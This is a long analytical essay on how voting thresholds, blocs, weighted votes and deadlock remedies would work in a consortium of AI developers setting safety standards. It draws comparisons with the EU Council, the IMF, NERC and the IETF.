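Let n be the number of members, q the number of votes a proposal needs (always more than half of n), and s the number of members in the bloc. The bloc cannot impose a standard if it has fewer than q votes, so q must be at least s + 1. It cannot veto one if the other members have at least q votes, so q must be at most n − s. Both can be true only if n is at least 2s + 1, which means the bloc has fewer than half the seats.

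In Alder's consortium of seven, a threshold of four, five or six votes prevents any single developer from imposing or vetoing a standard. If Alder always votes with one other firm, only thresholds of four and five still prevent both. With a bloc of three, only a threshold of four does. A bloc of four is a majority and can impose or veto a standard at any threshold.

The three founders of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI have even less choice. Each has one vote, so the threshold has to be two, because requiring all three votes would give every founder a veto. If Google and Anthropic voted together, OpenAI would lose every disagreement with them under a threshold of two. Under a threshold of three, it could block their proposals but not pass its own. To prevent Google and Anthropic from jointly imposing or vetoing a standard, the Authority would need at least two more members independent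 of them and a threshold of three out of five.

Blocs are a more serious worry on a board like the Frontier Model Forum's, whose six members include Amazon, Anthropic and Google. Amazon was due to own 14.7 per cent of Anthropic after its share sale in November 2026, and Google 13.7 per cent, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). If the three firms voted together, they would have half the seats. A majority requires four votes, so they could block any proposal but would need another member's support to pass one. Adding a seventh member from outside the bloc would end the veto, because the other four members could then form a majority.

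Nothing published shows that Anthropic, Amazon and Google vote together. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so they can't use them to instruct Anthropic. Their motives are also mixed. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that they rent chips to Anthropic and resell its models but also sell competing AI. A standard that cut Anthropic's sales would cost them money as investors but might earn them some as competitors. Microsoft also agreed to buy Anthropic shares. If every investor counted as part of the bloc, the bloc would have four of the six seats and could impose standards by simple majority.

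A bloc that cannot pass a standard alone may still need only one ally. With seven members and a threshold of four, a bloc of three and one ally can pass a standard that the other three members oppose. This counts as imposing the standard, because most of the members outside the bloc oppose it. To prevent this, the threshold must require the bloc to win support from at least half of the outsiders, so q must be at least (n + s)/2. Since q still cannot exceed n − s without giving the bloc a veto, the bloc can have no more than a third of the seats. A consortium would therefore need nine members, with a threshold of six, to prevent a bloc of three from either vetoing a standard or imposing one in this stricter sense.

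### What a higher threshold costs

Several thresholds would stop Alder when it acts alone, but some make it harder than others for the consortium to decide anything. The sociologist James Coleman proposed a way to measure this in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1971). He defined a body's "power to act" as the share of all possible coalitions that can pass a proposal.

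Seven members can divide into supporters and opponents in 2^7 ways, or 128. With a threshold of four, the coalitions that can pass a proposal include 35 with four members, 21 with five, seven with six and one with all seven. That makes 64 out of 128, or 50 per cent. Each extra vote removes a large part of what is left:

| Votes needed, out of seven | Largest bloc that cannot veto | Coalitions that can pass a proposal | Chance of passing if each member is 80% likely to support it |
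|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 members | 64 (50%) | 97% |
| 5 | 2 members | 29 (23%) | 85% |
| 6 | 1 member | 8 (6%) | 58% |
| 7 | None | 1 (1%) | 21% |

Coleman's measure treats every coalition as equally likely, as if each member voted by tossing a coin. Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices*, defends this because the measure is meant to describe the rule, which leaves members free to vote either way, rather than predict their votes. The last column is closer to a prediction, because a proposal rarely reaches a vote without some support, but it still assumes that members decide independently. If all seven always voted alike, a proposal's chance of passing would be 80 per cent at every threshold. Competing developers will often disagree about who should bear the cost of a rule, so a high threshold may be more of an obstacle for them than for members with similar interests.

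For a consortium worried only about a single dominant developer, the table supports a threshold of four. Thresholds of five and six give no extra protection against a firm acting alone, and they make adoption harder. Five may be justified if the members expect a bloc of two, because the bloc would need votes from three of the five outsiders to pass anything. Six is hard to justify in either case because it lets any two firms, such as Alder and a small company that depends on it, block a proposal.

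Giving several members a veto makes decisions much harder to pass. Coleman found that the rules of the United Nations Security Council nearly immobilised it from the beginning. The Council originally had eleven members and needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so only 57 of 2,048 possible coalitions, or 2.8 per cent, could pass a resolution. After it grew to fifteen members and required nine votes, the figure fell to 2.6 per cent.

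The founders of the Authority could create a milder version of the same problem by admitting four smaller companies, requiring four votes out of seven and keeping a veto for each founder. A proposal would then need the support of all three founders and at least one other member. Of the 128 possible coalitions, 15 meet this requirement, or 12 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without the vetoes. If each member were independently 80 per cent likely to support a proposal, the vetoes would reduce its chance of passing from 97 to 51 per cent.

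Blocs also change how easily a body can act, and the effect depends on how each bloc decides its vote. On a board of six with a threshold of four, 34 per cent of coalitions can pass a proposal. If three members decide by majority and then vote together, the figure rises to 44 per cent, because two of them can commit the third's vote. If the three support a proposal only when they all agree, it falls to 11 per cent. Coleman reached the same general conclusion about coalitions within larger bodies.

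Members can gain voting power by forming a bloc even when this lowers the average for the whole group, as Gelman showed in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*. In a consortium of seven with a threshold of four, each member has a 31 per cent chance of casting the deciding vote when all the others vote at random. If three members form a bloc and decide its position by majority, the chance rises to 44 per cent for each of them and falls to 12.5 per cent for each outsider, which lowers the average to 26 per cent. The threshold of four prevents this bloc from acting alone, but does little to discourage firms from forming it.

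### Weighted votes and the minimum-opponents rule

Equal votes may deter large developers from joining, so a consortium could count both firms and some measure of their size, much as the Council of the European Union counts both states and people. If votes were weighted by size alone, a threshold could prevent both a veto and an imposed standard only if the largest member held less than half the votes. With Alder at its original 55 per cent, any threshold would let it either impose standards or veto them.

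Suppose instead that Alder has 40 per cent of the weight and the other six have 20, 15, 10, 5, 5 and 5. A proposal needs the support of at least four members with at least 65 per cent of the weight. Alder can't impose anything, because it needs at least three allies with 25 per cent between them. But the others together have only 60 per cent, so Alder has a veto.

In this version, 38 of the 128 coalitions can pass a proposal, and Alder belongs to all of them. Leech calls such a member's power to prevent action "total", but notes that a veto does not make the member a dictator. A member's power to initiate action is the share of failing coalitions that would pass if it joined. For Alder this is 38 out of 90, or 42 per cent.

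Now add a minimum-opponents rule, so that a proposal with at least four supporters passes unless enough members oppose it, whatever their weight:

| Minimum number of opponents | Allies Alder needs to block | Coalitions that can pass a proposal | Share of those that would fail without Alder | Chance of passing if each member is 80% likely to support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0 | 38 | 100% | 77% |
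| 2 | 1 | 39 | 95% | 83% |
| 3 | 2 | 45 | 69% | 90% |
| 4 | 3 | 64 | 31% | 97% |

If blocking a proposal takes at least two firms instead of one, this adds one winning coalition, in which all six rivals agree against Alder. That is a small share of the 128 possible coalitions, but it matters more in practice because six firms that agree are not a random coalition, and they have the strongest complaint if Alder stops them. If blocking takes at least three firms, the rivals can overrule Alder even if one of them takes its side.

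Deadlock comes from the adoption threshold, here the 65 per cent condition. The four-member clause in the Council's rules removes some of it, as would any minimum number of opponents in this consortium, because such a rule can only turn failed proposals into successful ones. For the same reason, the rule cannot stop anyone from imposing a standard, so that protection has to come from the number of supporters a proposal needs.

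Lowering the 65 per cent condition to 60 would also end Alder's veto, since the other six have exactly 60 per cent. It would let slightly more coalitions pass a proposal, 42 compared with 39 under a minimum of two opponents. But if Alder's share grew to 41 per cent, its veto would return. A minimum-opponents rule prevents that veto however large Alder becomes, which is a considerable advantage in an industry where shares change within months.

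### Why the European Union's number does not transfer

The table also shows why a consortium of seven should not copy the Council's rule that a blocking minority must have at least four members. A proposal needs four supporters, so any four opponents can already block it. If fewer than four opponents can never block it, weight never decides a vote. The four smallest firms, with 25 per cent of the weight, could pass a standard over the objections of the three largest, with 75 per cent. This is equivalent to one vote per member, and Alder would probably see it that way. In the Council, population still decides the result whenever between four and 12 states oppose a Commission proposal.

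Copying the proportion would be no better. Four out of 27 is about one in seven, so a consortium of seven would require only one opponent to block a decision, and Alder would keep its veto. The EU's formula for votes in which only some states take part would still require two.

The minimum number of members needed to block should be larger than any bloc the founders expect, but small enough that voting weight can still decide some votes. With seven members and a requirement of four supporters, that leaves two or three. Three is probably better, because under a minimum of two, Alder could block with the help of one firm that depends on it for computing power. A bloc of three would meet either minimum, and the founders would then have to admit more members or give up weighted voting. They should also state how the minimum changes as firms join, since a minimum of three would be a much weaker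 safeguard in a consortium of thirty.

### What the weights could measure

Population works fairly well as a voting weight for states because a government cannot change it quickly and official statisticians count it. None of the obvious measures for an AI developer has both advantages.

Votes based on membership fees would be cheap to buy. The Frontier Model Forum had $3 million in revenue in the 2025 financial year. If its six members had each paid $500,000 of that, and votes had been proportional to fees, one member could have obtained half the votes by paying another $2 million. Anthropic received about $2 million in revenue every sixteen minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A consortium could limit how much each member pays, but if every large developer paid the maximum, they would all have the same number of votes.

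Revenue is harder to buy but depends on accounting. A consortium would have to decide whether to record the full price of a sale or only the developer's share, and also whose sale it was. Cloud marketplaces, the online shops where companies such as Amazon resell other firms' software, supplied 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That was about $7.8 billion of $16.3 billion. The consortium could credit it to Anthropic, to the marketplace's owner or partly to each. If it credited the full amount to both, firms that sold through each other would gain votes relative to other members.

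If votes depended on computing power, the consortium would have to decide who gets the votes for rented chips. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036. Amazon owns the data centres and Anthropic uses them, so either could claim the votes. If the consortium counted contracts, a developer could gain votes by signing for capacity it would not use for years. If it counted actual use, it would depend on figures that developers prefer to keep secret. The more serious problem for a safety body is that a developer would gain power over the rules by training larger models.

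A consortium could limit manipulation by averaging revenue over three years and having an outside auditor apply one accounting method to everyone. It could also sort developers into a few broad size classes, each with a fixed weight, so that small changes in the figures rarely changed anyone's votes. In a fast-growing industry, however, averaging would leave a developer that had recently overtaken its rivals with fewer votes than they had.

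Under a 65 per cent condition, a cap on any one member's weight prevents a single-member veto only if it is 35 per cent or lower. Intelsat's cap of 40 per cent would leave Alder's share unchanged and its veto intact. Equal votes remove the need to measure each member's weight, but they give a large developer a reason to bring in friendly firms as members, so the consortium would need limits on related companies.

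### The American veto at the International Monetary Fund

At the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial crisis, a high threshold gives the United States a veto over major decisions. A country's votes depend mainly on its quota, its core contribution to the Fund. The United States has 16.49 per cent of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). Most day-to-day decisions need 50 per cent, so the United States needs many allies to pass or block them. Major decisions need 85 per cent, and the other 190 members together have 83.51 per cent, so they cannot reach the threshold without the United States.

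Requiring a minimum number of supporters as well does not change this. According to an IMF list of special majorities, an amendment to the Fund's founding agreement needs three-fifths of the members as well as 85 per cent of the votes. The United States could therefore block an amendment that all 190 other members supported. If the rules required at least two opponents to block an amendment, the United States would lose its sole veto, but it could still block one with a single ally of any size.

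The veto was deliberate. Leech recounts that during the negotiations of the 1940s, the American side proposed a four-fifths majority for major decisions when the United States had 33 per cent of the votes. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, preferred simple majorities. He warned that under the American rule, the United States would find it as hard to change things as others would to act against it. Small groups could also use the rule to block decisions, and Keynes thought the gold-producing countries might stop the United States from raising the gold value of the dollar.

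Leech's calculations support Keynes. As the threshold rises, the overall voting power of each of the five largest members falls, including the United States. At 85 per cent, almost every measure of power is close to zero except the American power to prevent action. The United States accepted this because it did not trust the new institutions. Alder might make the same choice if it cared more about avoiding bad rules than about getting good ones.

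The veto has also let the United States block changes to the voting shares that give it the veto. In 2019 it blocked a redistribution of votes that most members supported, according to Bretton Woods Project's *US blocks IMF voting rights redistribution* (2019). The members settled for an American proposal to extend a separate lending arrangement, which kept money available without changing anyone's votes. In 2023 they approved a large increase in quotas, but by December 2025 the reform still could not begin because Congress had not passed the legislation the United States needed to take part.

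GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* cites reports that the formula used in 2010 would now reduce the United States' vote share by about 2.5 percentage points, to about 14 per cent, which is below the 15 per cent it needs to keep its veto. The largest member can therefore block the update that would end its veto.

A consortium could avoid this by writing a formula for the weights into its founding agreement and recalculating them every year without a vote. It would still need a procedure for correcting a bad formula, and the minimum-opponents rule should apply there too. Otherwise Alder could still block changes to how the weights are calculated, even after losing its veto over standards.

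### When no standard exists yet

Every rule that makes blocking easier protects the status quo. A new consortium usually starts with no standard, so these rules most benefit the developer that wants the weakest standard.

Leech repeats Coleman's example of farmers whose land adjoins a stream. Any farmer can pollute the stream without asking the others, but stopping the pollution takes a collective decision, probably by majority. AI developers are in much the same position before they have a standard. Alder can release an untested model by itself, but its rivals need a vote to stop it.

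In the testing example from the case for consent, the six smaller developers would accept at most 30, 30, 25, 20, 20 and 15 days of outside testing, and Alder would accept three. If each firm has one vote, the longest period that can pass is 20 days with a threshold of four or five, 15 days with six, and three days with seven. Raising the threshold moves the standard towards what Alder, the least cautious member, would accept.

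Once a standard exists, a blocking minority can also protect it from being weakened. This suggests setting a lower threshold for adopting or strengthening a safeguard than for weakening one. No voting body appears to have tried this, so the case for it rests on reasoning alone.

Suppose four of the seven developers want a rule that everyone must report a serious incident within three days. If adoption and repeal both need five votes, the rule never passes. If both need four, it passes, but a single supporter that changes its mind can join the three opponents and repeal it. If adoption needs four votes and weakening or repeal needs five, the rule survives one defection, or two if weakening or repeal needs six.

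The threshold for weakening a rule should be at most six votes. If it were seven, one firm could preserve any rule forever. For example, if Alder had persuaded three others to make its testing platform compulsory, it could keep collecting the fees even after all three regretted it. The formula for equal votes therefore applies to repeal as well, so the threshold can be at most n − s, where s is the size of the largest bloc that should not have a veto.

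Members would have to agree on which proposals weaken a standard, which will often be unclear. A developer might propose replacing thirty days of human testing with ten days of automated testing and a duty to report incidents. Supporters would call this stronger so that it needed only four votes, and opponents would call it weaker so that it needed six. The consortium's technical staff could classify proposals, subject to appeal, but this would give them some of the power the founders wanted to keep. Splitting a mixed proposal into separate votes would help only when each part made sense on its own.

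A rule that is harder to repeal may also be harder to adopt. A developer that is unsure whether a test works might vote for a trial but reject a test that takes six votes to undo. Outdated tests could also accumulate and burden small firms most. Automatic expiry would prevent that, but it would again let the least cautious developer escape the standard, this time by waiting for it to lapse. It seems better to set a review date at which members can replace the standard with an equally strong one by four votes, and to keep the existing standard in force until they do. Someone would again have to judge whether the replacement is equally strong.

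### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock considered how a person would choose a voting rule before knowing what the group would vote on in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. As a rule requires more people to agree, the harm that others' decisions might do to that person falls, reaching zero under unanimity, but the time and effort needed to reach agreement rise. The best rule for that person is the one that minimizes the sum of the two.

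Agreement gets harder to reach as the voting threshold rises, and the difficulty grows especially fast near unanimity. When a proposal needs four votes out of seven, the others can ignore a member that asks too much for its support and seek another vote instead. When it needs all seven, each member has what Buchanan and Tullock call "a monopoly of an essential resource", its consent, and can hold out for most of the benefit. They also saw no reason for simple majority to be the best rule in general.

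Alder and a small rival could both reason carefully and still prefer different thresholds. Suppose, with invented figures, that reaching agreement costs each firm $4 million a year with a threshold of four votes, $6 million with five, $12 million with six and $30 million with seven. At those same thresholds, the small firm expects to lose $12 million, $7 million, $3 million and nothing from decisions it opposes. Its total is lowest with five votes, at $13 million. Alder has more products for a bad rule to delay, and expects to lose $40 million, $25 million, $10 million and nothing. Its total is lowest with six votes, at $22 million. A threshold of seven would give Alder a veto but raise its total to $30 million, because it would have to bargain with six other firms that had vetoes too.

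The theory also supports different thresholds for different decisions. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could take away an established right. In their example, a city's zoning rules may require nearly all the neighbouring owners to consent before the permitted use of one plot can change. Others come to rely on a safety standard, as they do on zoning rules, which is a reason to make it difficult to weaken.

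But Alder could turn the same argument around and say that its freedom to release models is the established right, so a new safeguard should need near-unanimity. Nothing in the theory settles which right comes first. The better answer to Alder is that the people a dangerous model might harm have no vote in the consortium. Buchanan and Tullock's calculation includes only costs to those who choose the rule, so seven developers could find a threshold that suits them all and still leave the public badly protected. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter of their book, they count a failure to act together as a cost. For AI standards, much of that cost falls on outsiders, which favours a lower threshold for adopting safeguards than the developers would choose.

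If the threshold for adopting a rule is too low, members may let the consortium govern fewer subjects. Buchanan and Tullock argue that people will hand more subjects over to a group if its rule protects them better, up to the point where agreement becomes too difficult. Developers that fear being outvoted might let the consortium write rules on incident reports but not on release dates. A threshold of five on a wide range of subjects could therefore do more for safety than a threshold of four on a narrow range.

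This analysis assumes that members are unsure which side they will be on in later votes. Buchanan and Tullock say it has little relevance where one coalition is predictable and already has the advantage, because a dominant group would never choose, on economic grounds, rules that gave others an equal part. Alder holds such an advantage, with 40 per cent of the weight and no prospect of losing it. The founders of the Authority may not have a dominant member among them, so they have more reason to agree on a threshold that restrains the largest member now than they would once one of them is clearly ahead.

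## What coalition thresholds cost in delay and deadlock

The passage rates calculated for Alder's consortium treat each proposal as a single vote. In practice, members can negotiate for months before they vote, rewrite a draft until it passes, or drop it without a vote. The records of bodies that require broad agreement give a better idea of how long decisions take, although none of these bodies consists of AI developers.

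### What the Council's votes show and hide

Most laws that need a qualified majority in the Council of the European Union pass without opposition. *Qualified majority voting from the Single European Act to the present day*, a study from the Jacques Delors Institute, drew on voting data and interviews with Council members. On average, states voted against or abstained on fewer than a quarter of the acts that required a qualified majority.

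Agreement in the EU Council has since become less common. EUmatrix's *EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels* (2026) examined more than 1,700 decisions made between July 2009 and March 2025. It attributes part of the disagreement before 2020 to the United Kingdom, but found that unanimous decisions stayed less frequent after the country left. Governments agreed more often during the Covid-19 pandemic and the early phase of the war in Ukraine, but disagreement then returned. A fairly small group of governments accounts for a disproportionate share of the dissent.

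More dissent does not mean more deadlock. When a law passes over opposition, the threshold has worked as intended, since under unanimity a single vote against would have stopped the law. Deadlock is harder to measure because these figures cover only the decisions that the Council took. Its president normally decides when to call a vote, and the Council of the EU explains that the ambassadors' early votes help the president judge whether a decision is ready. A president who sees a blocking minority forming can wait, which leaves no failed vote to count. A consortium that published only its votes would hide its deadlocks in the same way. If it also published the date of every proposal, outsiders could see how long each one had waited.

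In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that would have required online services to detect child sexual abuse material. Several governments objected to the scanning of private, encrypted messages, and together they formed a blocking minority. Successive Council presidencies rewrote the text or postponed a vote. Germany came out against compulsory scanning in October 2025, and the Danish presidency then removed it from the text. The Council agreed on its position that November, three and a half years after the proposal, and still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

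The four-member clause made no difference here, because the opponents always numbered more than three. Whether the delay did harm depends on one's view of the scanning, because it lost supporters years of detection but also prevented what opponents regarded as mass surveillance. The blocking minority removed the part of the law that its members disliked most, but did not stop the law itself.

### Voting by segment in the electricity industry

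The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a closer comparison because the industry it regulates votes on the rules that bind it. NERC writes reliability standards for the power grid, and they become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

NERC sorts its voters into ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, electricity marketers, large users and small users. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a white paper from a task force on reforming the process, sets out the formula. Each segment's support is its votes in favour divided by all its votes, leaving out abstentions and any vote against that comes without comments. A standard passes if the average support across segments is at least two-thirds and at least three quarters of the companies and individuals that joined the ballot respond.

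A segment with fewer than ten voters gets a tenth of a full segment's weight for each voter. Otherwise, a company that was the only voter in its segment would have as much influence as all the transmission owners together.

If all ten segments have full weight, the formula makes blocking steadily easier as more segments oppose a standard:

| Segments entirely against | Average support needed in the other segments |
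|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 4 | Cannot pass |

One segment therefore can't defeat a standard that the rest of the industry broadly supports, and two segments can't pass anything by themselves. Law Insider's *Regional Hearing of Compliance Matters* explicitly states a similar principle for the regional panels that hear disputes about violations, where no two sectors may control a matter and no single sector may veto one. In the ballots on standards, only four segments together can be certain of blocking, though three can do it if there are even a few doubters in the others.

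A safety consortium could copy this by putting developers in one segment and cloud providers, business customers, insurers and independent testers in others. Alder would then be one voter in one segment, whatever its revenue.

NERC's experience suggests two problems with this. A company and its affiliates may vote in every segment for which they qualify, and some respondents to the task force's survey complained that large utilities with several lines of business can dominate. Google would raise the same problem because it both develops models and rents out computing power. The second problem is low participation. Four of the ten segments have never reached full weight, and the two for electricity users are chronically short of voters. The customers who suffer in a blackout therefore have less weight than the formula was meant to give them. An AI consortium might find it equally hard to recruit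 customers to read and vote on technical drafts.

### What happened when ballots failed

In November 2020, NERC published a report on solar plants that had unexpectedly stopped supplying power during a grid disturbance. The thresholds in NERC's standard for reporting such events suited large conventional power stations, so companies did not have to report even widespread losses of solar power. NERC had to rely on a slower, voluntary scheme.

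Work on a new reporting standard began in May 2023. The first draft received 32.34 per cent support that September, less than half of what it needed. The response rate was 92.58 per cent of the ballot pool, so low turnout was not the reason. The drafters revised the text twice before a second ballot. The standard did not come before NERC's board for adoption until June 2026, according to its *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026).

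That is more than five and a half years after the report. The voting threshold can explain only part of the delay, because almost half of that time had passed before anyone voted. The case is still a warning for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which also plans to write rules on reporting incidents. A reporting rule requires less of companies than most safety rules do, yet two thirds of the first vote on this one went against it.

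NERC moved faster when FERC, its federal supervisor, set a deadline. FERC had ordered standards by 4 November 2024 for solar plants, wind farms and batteries, which can disconnect themselves when the grid's voltage or frequency fluctuates. A draft that would require this equipment to stay connected during a disturbance, or "ride through" it, failed in several ballots. In August 2024, NERC announced that its board had invoked Section 321 of its rules, a power to complete a standard when the usual process has failed. FERC (2025) approved the result eleven months later.

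The board used the same power a second time in 2024, on a cold-weather standard for generators. It had held the power for more than a decade before first using it.

In July 2026, two years after the failed ballots, a revised version of the ride-through standard passed with 88.12 per cent. The New York State Reliability Council, which voted against it, reports the figure in its *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026). The companies may have come to accept the rule, or they may simply have preferred the revision, but the effect of a vote against had also changed. In 2024 it meant no new rule for the time being, whereas in 2026 it meant keeping the rule that FERC had already approved.

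NERC had tried smaller reforms before these failures. Since late 2023, drafters have been able to skip the final ballot if a standard already has 85 per cent support, and to shorten comment periods when they put a revised draft to a vote. NERC's staff found that these changes saved only a modest amount of time.

The 2025 task force therefore considered replacing the open ballot with a standing body of 22 people, two from each of eleven sectors. A company and its affiliates would belong to only one sector, and each representative would have to explain every vote in writing. For standards that FERC had ordered, the ballot would be advisory and the board would decide. Another option was to replace voting with public comments. Many of the survey's respondents wanted to keep the two-thirds threshold to protect against poorly supported standards.

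NERC's board accepted the task force's final recommendations in February 2026. Curry's *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* reports that they include a smaller ballot body of around 24 members, and that some utilities fear losing varied expertise. WIRAB (2026), which advises on the grid for western states and provinces, supported the reform but wanted fast tracks to be rare. It argued that speed does not in itself improve reliability, and that short deadlines are hardest on regions with complicated grids. Small AI developers could make a similar complaint about deadlines, since a company with three safety engineers needs longer to check a draft than one with three hundred.

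### Commercial stakes and internet standards

The same threshold can produce much longer delays once members have more money at stake. The IETF is a rare case where researchers can measure this, because it kept its rule of rough consensus while the internet turned from an academic project into a business.

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) sets out a theory of when delay is wasteful. Each committee member sponsors a technology, the technologies improve over time, and a proposal becomes the standard only if every member accepts it. Some delay is useful because a better design may appear. But a member has a reason to hold out if the choice of its technology would earn it licence fees or a head start. If the winner could compensate the losers at no extra cost, the committee would still stop at the best time for the group. Delay becomes excessive only when the winner gains more than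 the losers and compensation is costly.

Simcoe then collected 3,521 drafts submitted to IETF working groups from 1993 to 2003 and analysed the 2,601 with at least one revision. He estimated the commercial stakes in each group from the share of email domains on its mailing list that ended in .com or .net. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

Busy commercial groups might also be slower because they handle harder technical problems. Simcoe therefore used the IETF's informational and experimental documents as a comparison. They go through the same publication process, often in the same groups, but the IETF does not endorse them as standards, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If commercial participation delayed standards more than it delayed these documents, the difference would probably come from conflict over who gained.

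Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies that a typical standard took about eight months longer. The average standard took 774 days from first submission to final revision, compared with 595 for documents without endorsement.

This comparison could be distorted if authors who met strong resistance gave up on endorsement and published their draft as an informational document. Simcoe checked for this by counting words such as "must" and "required" in the first version of each draft, a sign of what its authors originally intended. The study also can't show how much time a lower threshold would have saved, because the IETF's rule did not change.

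Both of Simcoe's conditions for wasteful delay seem to hold for AI developers. A rule on testing can determine which company releases first, and standards bodies often avoid cash payments between rivals for fear of antitrust lawsuits. Any concessions, such as a later deadline for small firms, would therefore have to be part of the standard.

Adding members without a commercial interest may not speed up decisions. Drafts from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer than other drafts, and Simcoe suggests these authors were less able or less willing to make concessions.

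Drafting can take longer than voting. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, for standards to support the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline and adopted exceptional measures in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its first vote could be published without the usual second one. Skipping the second vote saves some months, but members can no longer reject changes that the drafters make after the first vote. Neither skipping a vote nor lowering the threshold would have sped up drafts that were not ready for a vote.

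### When members vote on private evidence

So far the members who blocked a standard have mostly been protecting their interests, but members can also block one because they are wrong. O'Hare (2026), in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, simulated this with three parties that shared a rule for screening items and voted on changes to it, each according to its private records. The work was prompted by a problem in the space industry, where companies apply the same public limits to electronic parts but keep their test results secret.

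When two of three votes were enough, a change that harmed one party passed because it did not affect the other two. Two parties that wanted opposite corrections could each get theirs adopted, so the rule went back and forth. Unanimity stopped this but created other errors. When some records contained mistakes, a party that was wrong vetoed the correct change in 32 of 200 simulated cases (16 per cent). In another test, the only limit that all three accepted fell in a gap in one party's records, and it broke as many decisions as it fixed.

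These results illustrate such mistakes but don't estimate how often companies would make them. They come from a small pilot in which the parties could not bargain, explain themselves or change their minds. The pilot also had only three voters, which leaves no threshold between a simple majority and unanimity, so it can't test the intermediate rules that suit a consortium of seven. O'Hare, who works for a consultancy, was also proposing an alternative to voting.

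Voting can also reveal a party's secret limit, a less obvious finding that may matter more to AI developers. One party made a series of proposals, watched how its rival voted, and after nine attempts estimated the rival's limit at 37, when the true value was 38. Publishing only the vote totals did not always prevent this.

Suppose Alder proposes that any model scoring above 60 on a biology test needs extra safeguards, then tries 65, then 70. If a rival opposes every threshold that its unreleased model would exceed, Alder can find out roughly how capable that model is. A consortium could limit how often members may reintroduce a failed proposal, though this would also slow down honest revisions, or it could let only its staff propose numerical thresholds.

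O'Hare also tried a rule under which a veto stood only if an independent laboratory re-measured the disputed cases and confirmed it. This resolved the conflicts, but that was guaranteed because the simulated laboratory always gave the right answer. Real evaluators of AI models make mistakes, but they could still expose a veto with no evidence behind it, which a requirement to give technical reasons cannot do.

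### Ways out of a deadlock

Every remedy for deadlock gives someone more power when the members cannot agree. If the voting threshold falls over time, as Intelsat's did for some decisions after sixty days, the larger group of members gains that power.

In the earlier example of outside testing, a threshold of six votes out of seven allows at most 15 days. If the threshold falls to four after sixty days, the five firms that would accept 20 days only have to wait. Alder and its most reluctant rival know this from the start, so they have a reason to bargain early, perhaps over when the rule takes effect. But the five have less reason to settle for 15 days now. A falling threshold is the lower threshold with a compulsory period of negotiation, so the founders should choose the final number as carefully as the first.

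A consortium could also adopt a proposal unless enough members object. *Voting in the Council of the European Union* (2012) lists this among the Council's procedures as reversed qualified majority voting. When the Commission recommends certain penalties against euro countries that break the budget rules, its recommendation takes effect unless a qualified majority of states rejects it within ten days.

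A reversed vote counts silence as support, which could help a consortium whose members are too busy to study every draft. NERC's task force found that some people voted against standards simply because they had not read them. The number of objections needed to reject a draft matters, though. If it takes four out of seven, the result is the same as an ordinary majority vote whenever everyone takes part, and a draft requiring 20 days of testing would pass. If it takes five, a draft requiring 25 days would survive, because only four firms object to it. Three developers could then impose a standard on the other four if whoever writes the drafts agreed with them. Four objections is the safer number, and staff whom no single member can appoint should write the drafts.

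Members may find it easier to accept a standard that expires, because they can try a test for six months and drop it if it doesn't work. But as the expiry date approaches, they face the same disagreement again, now with a deadline. While the proposal on child sexual abuse material was stuck, a temporary EU law let companies scan for such material voluntarily, and legislators had to extend it in 2024 because no permanent law was ready. Alder would gain from letting a testing rule lapse, so a temporary standard works better if it renews automatically unless four of the seven members vote to end it.

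NERC's experience supports the last remedy, a default rule from a supervisor. FERC set a deadline, and the board stepped in only after repeated industry ballots had failed. This produced a standard without lowering the threshold for everything else. Companies knew of the threat in advance and still voted against, so a default can ensure that there is a rule afterwards, but it does not always make members compromise.

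Without a government supervisor, the Authority's founders would have to create a substitute. Their founding agreement could let a panel of independent governors set an interim standard after members rejected two drafts on the same subject, or after a fixed period passed without a vote. The agreement could limit the panel's power by letting it choose only among drafts that members had already proposed. A developer that proposed three days of testing would then risk losing to one that proposed 20, and might do better by proposing ten. Unlike FERC, the panel would have no power to make Alder comply.

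A combination of these remedies looks best for a consortium without a government behind it. They are least necessary when the threshold is four votes out of seven. If large developers insist on five or six, lowering the threshold to four after a short wait would do the most to prevent deadlock, and the independent panel would help when even four members cannot agree.

### Delay when models change every few months

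Electricity companies build equipment that lasts for decades, so a standard that arrives three years late still covers most of the equipment it was meant for. AI models are replaced much sooner. If each of the seven developers released a new model every four months, they would release 14 more models before the standard applied if it were delayed by an extra eight months, the amount Simcoe attributed to commercial conflict. They would release about 45 in the 774 days that an average internet standard took.

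The standard might also be out of date by the time it arrived. If developers took 774 days to agree on a test, a model that was new when they started would have been in use for two years. Its successors might answer every question correctly, in which case the test couldn't show which of them needed more safeguards.

A consortium could reduce this problem by voting on the lasting parts of a standard and leaving the rest to its staff. Members might decide by four votes that outsiders must test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge, how long the testing must last, and what a developer must do if its model fails. Staff would then choose the questions and update the passing score. Each update would take effect after two weeks unless four members objected, so a new test would no longer have to wait for another round of negotiation.

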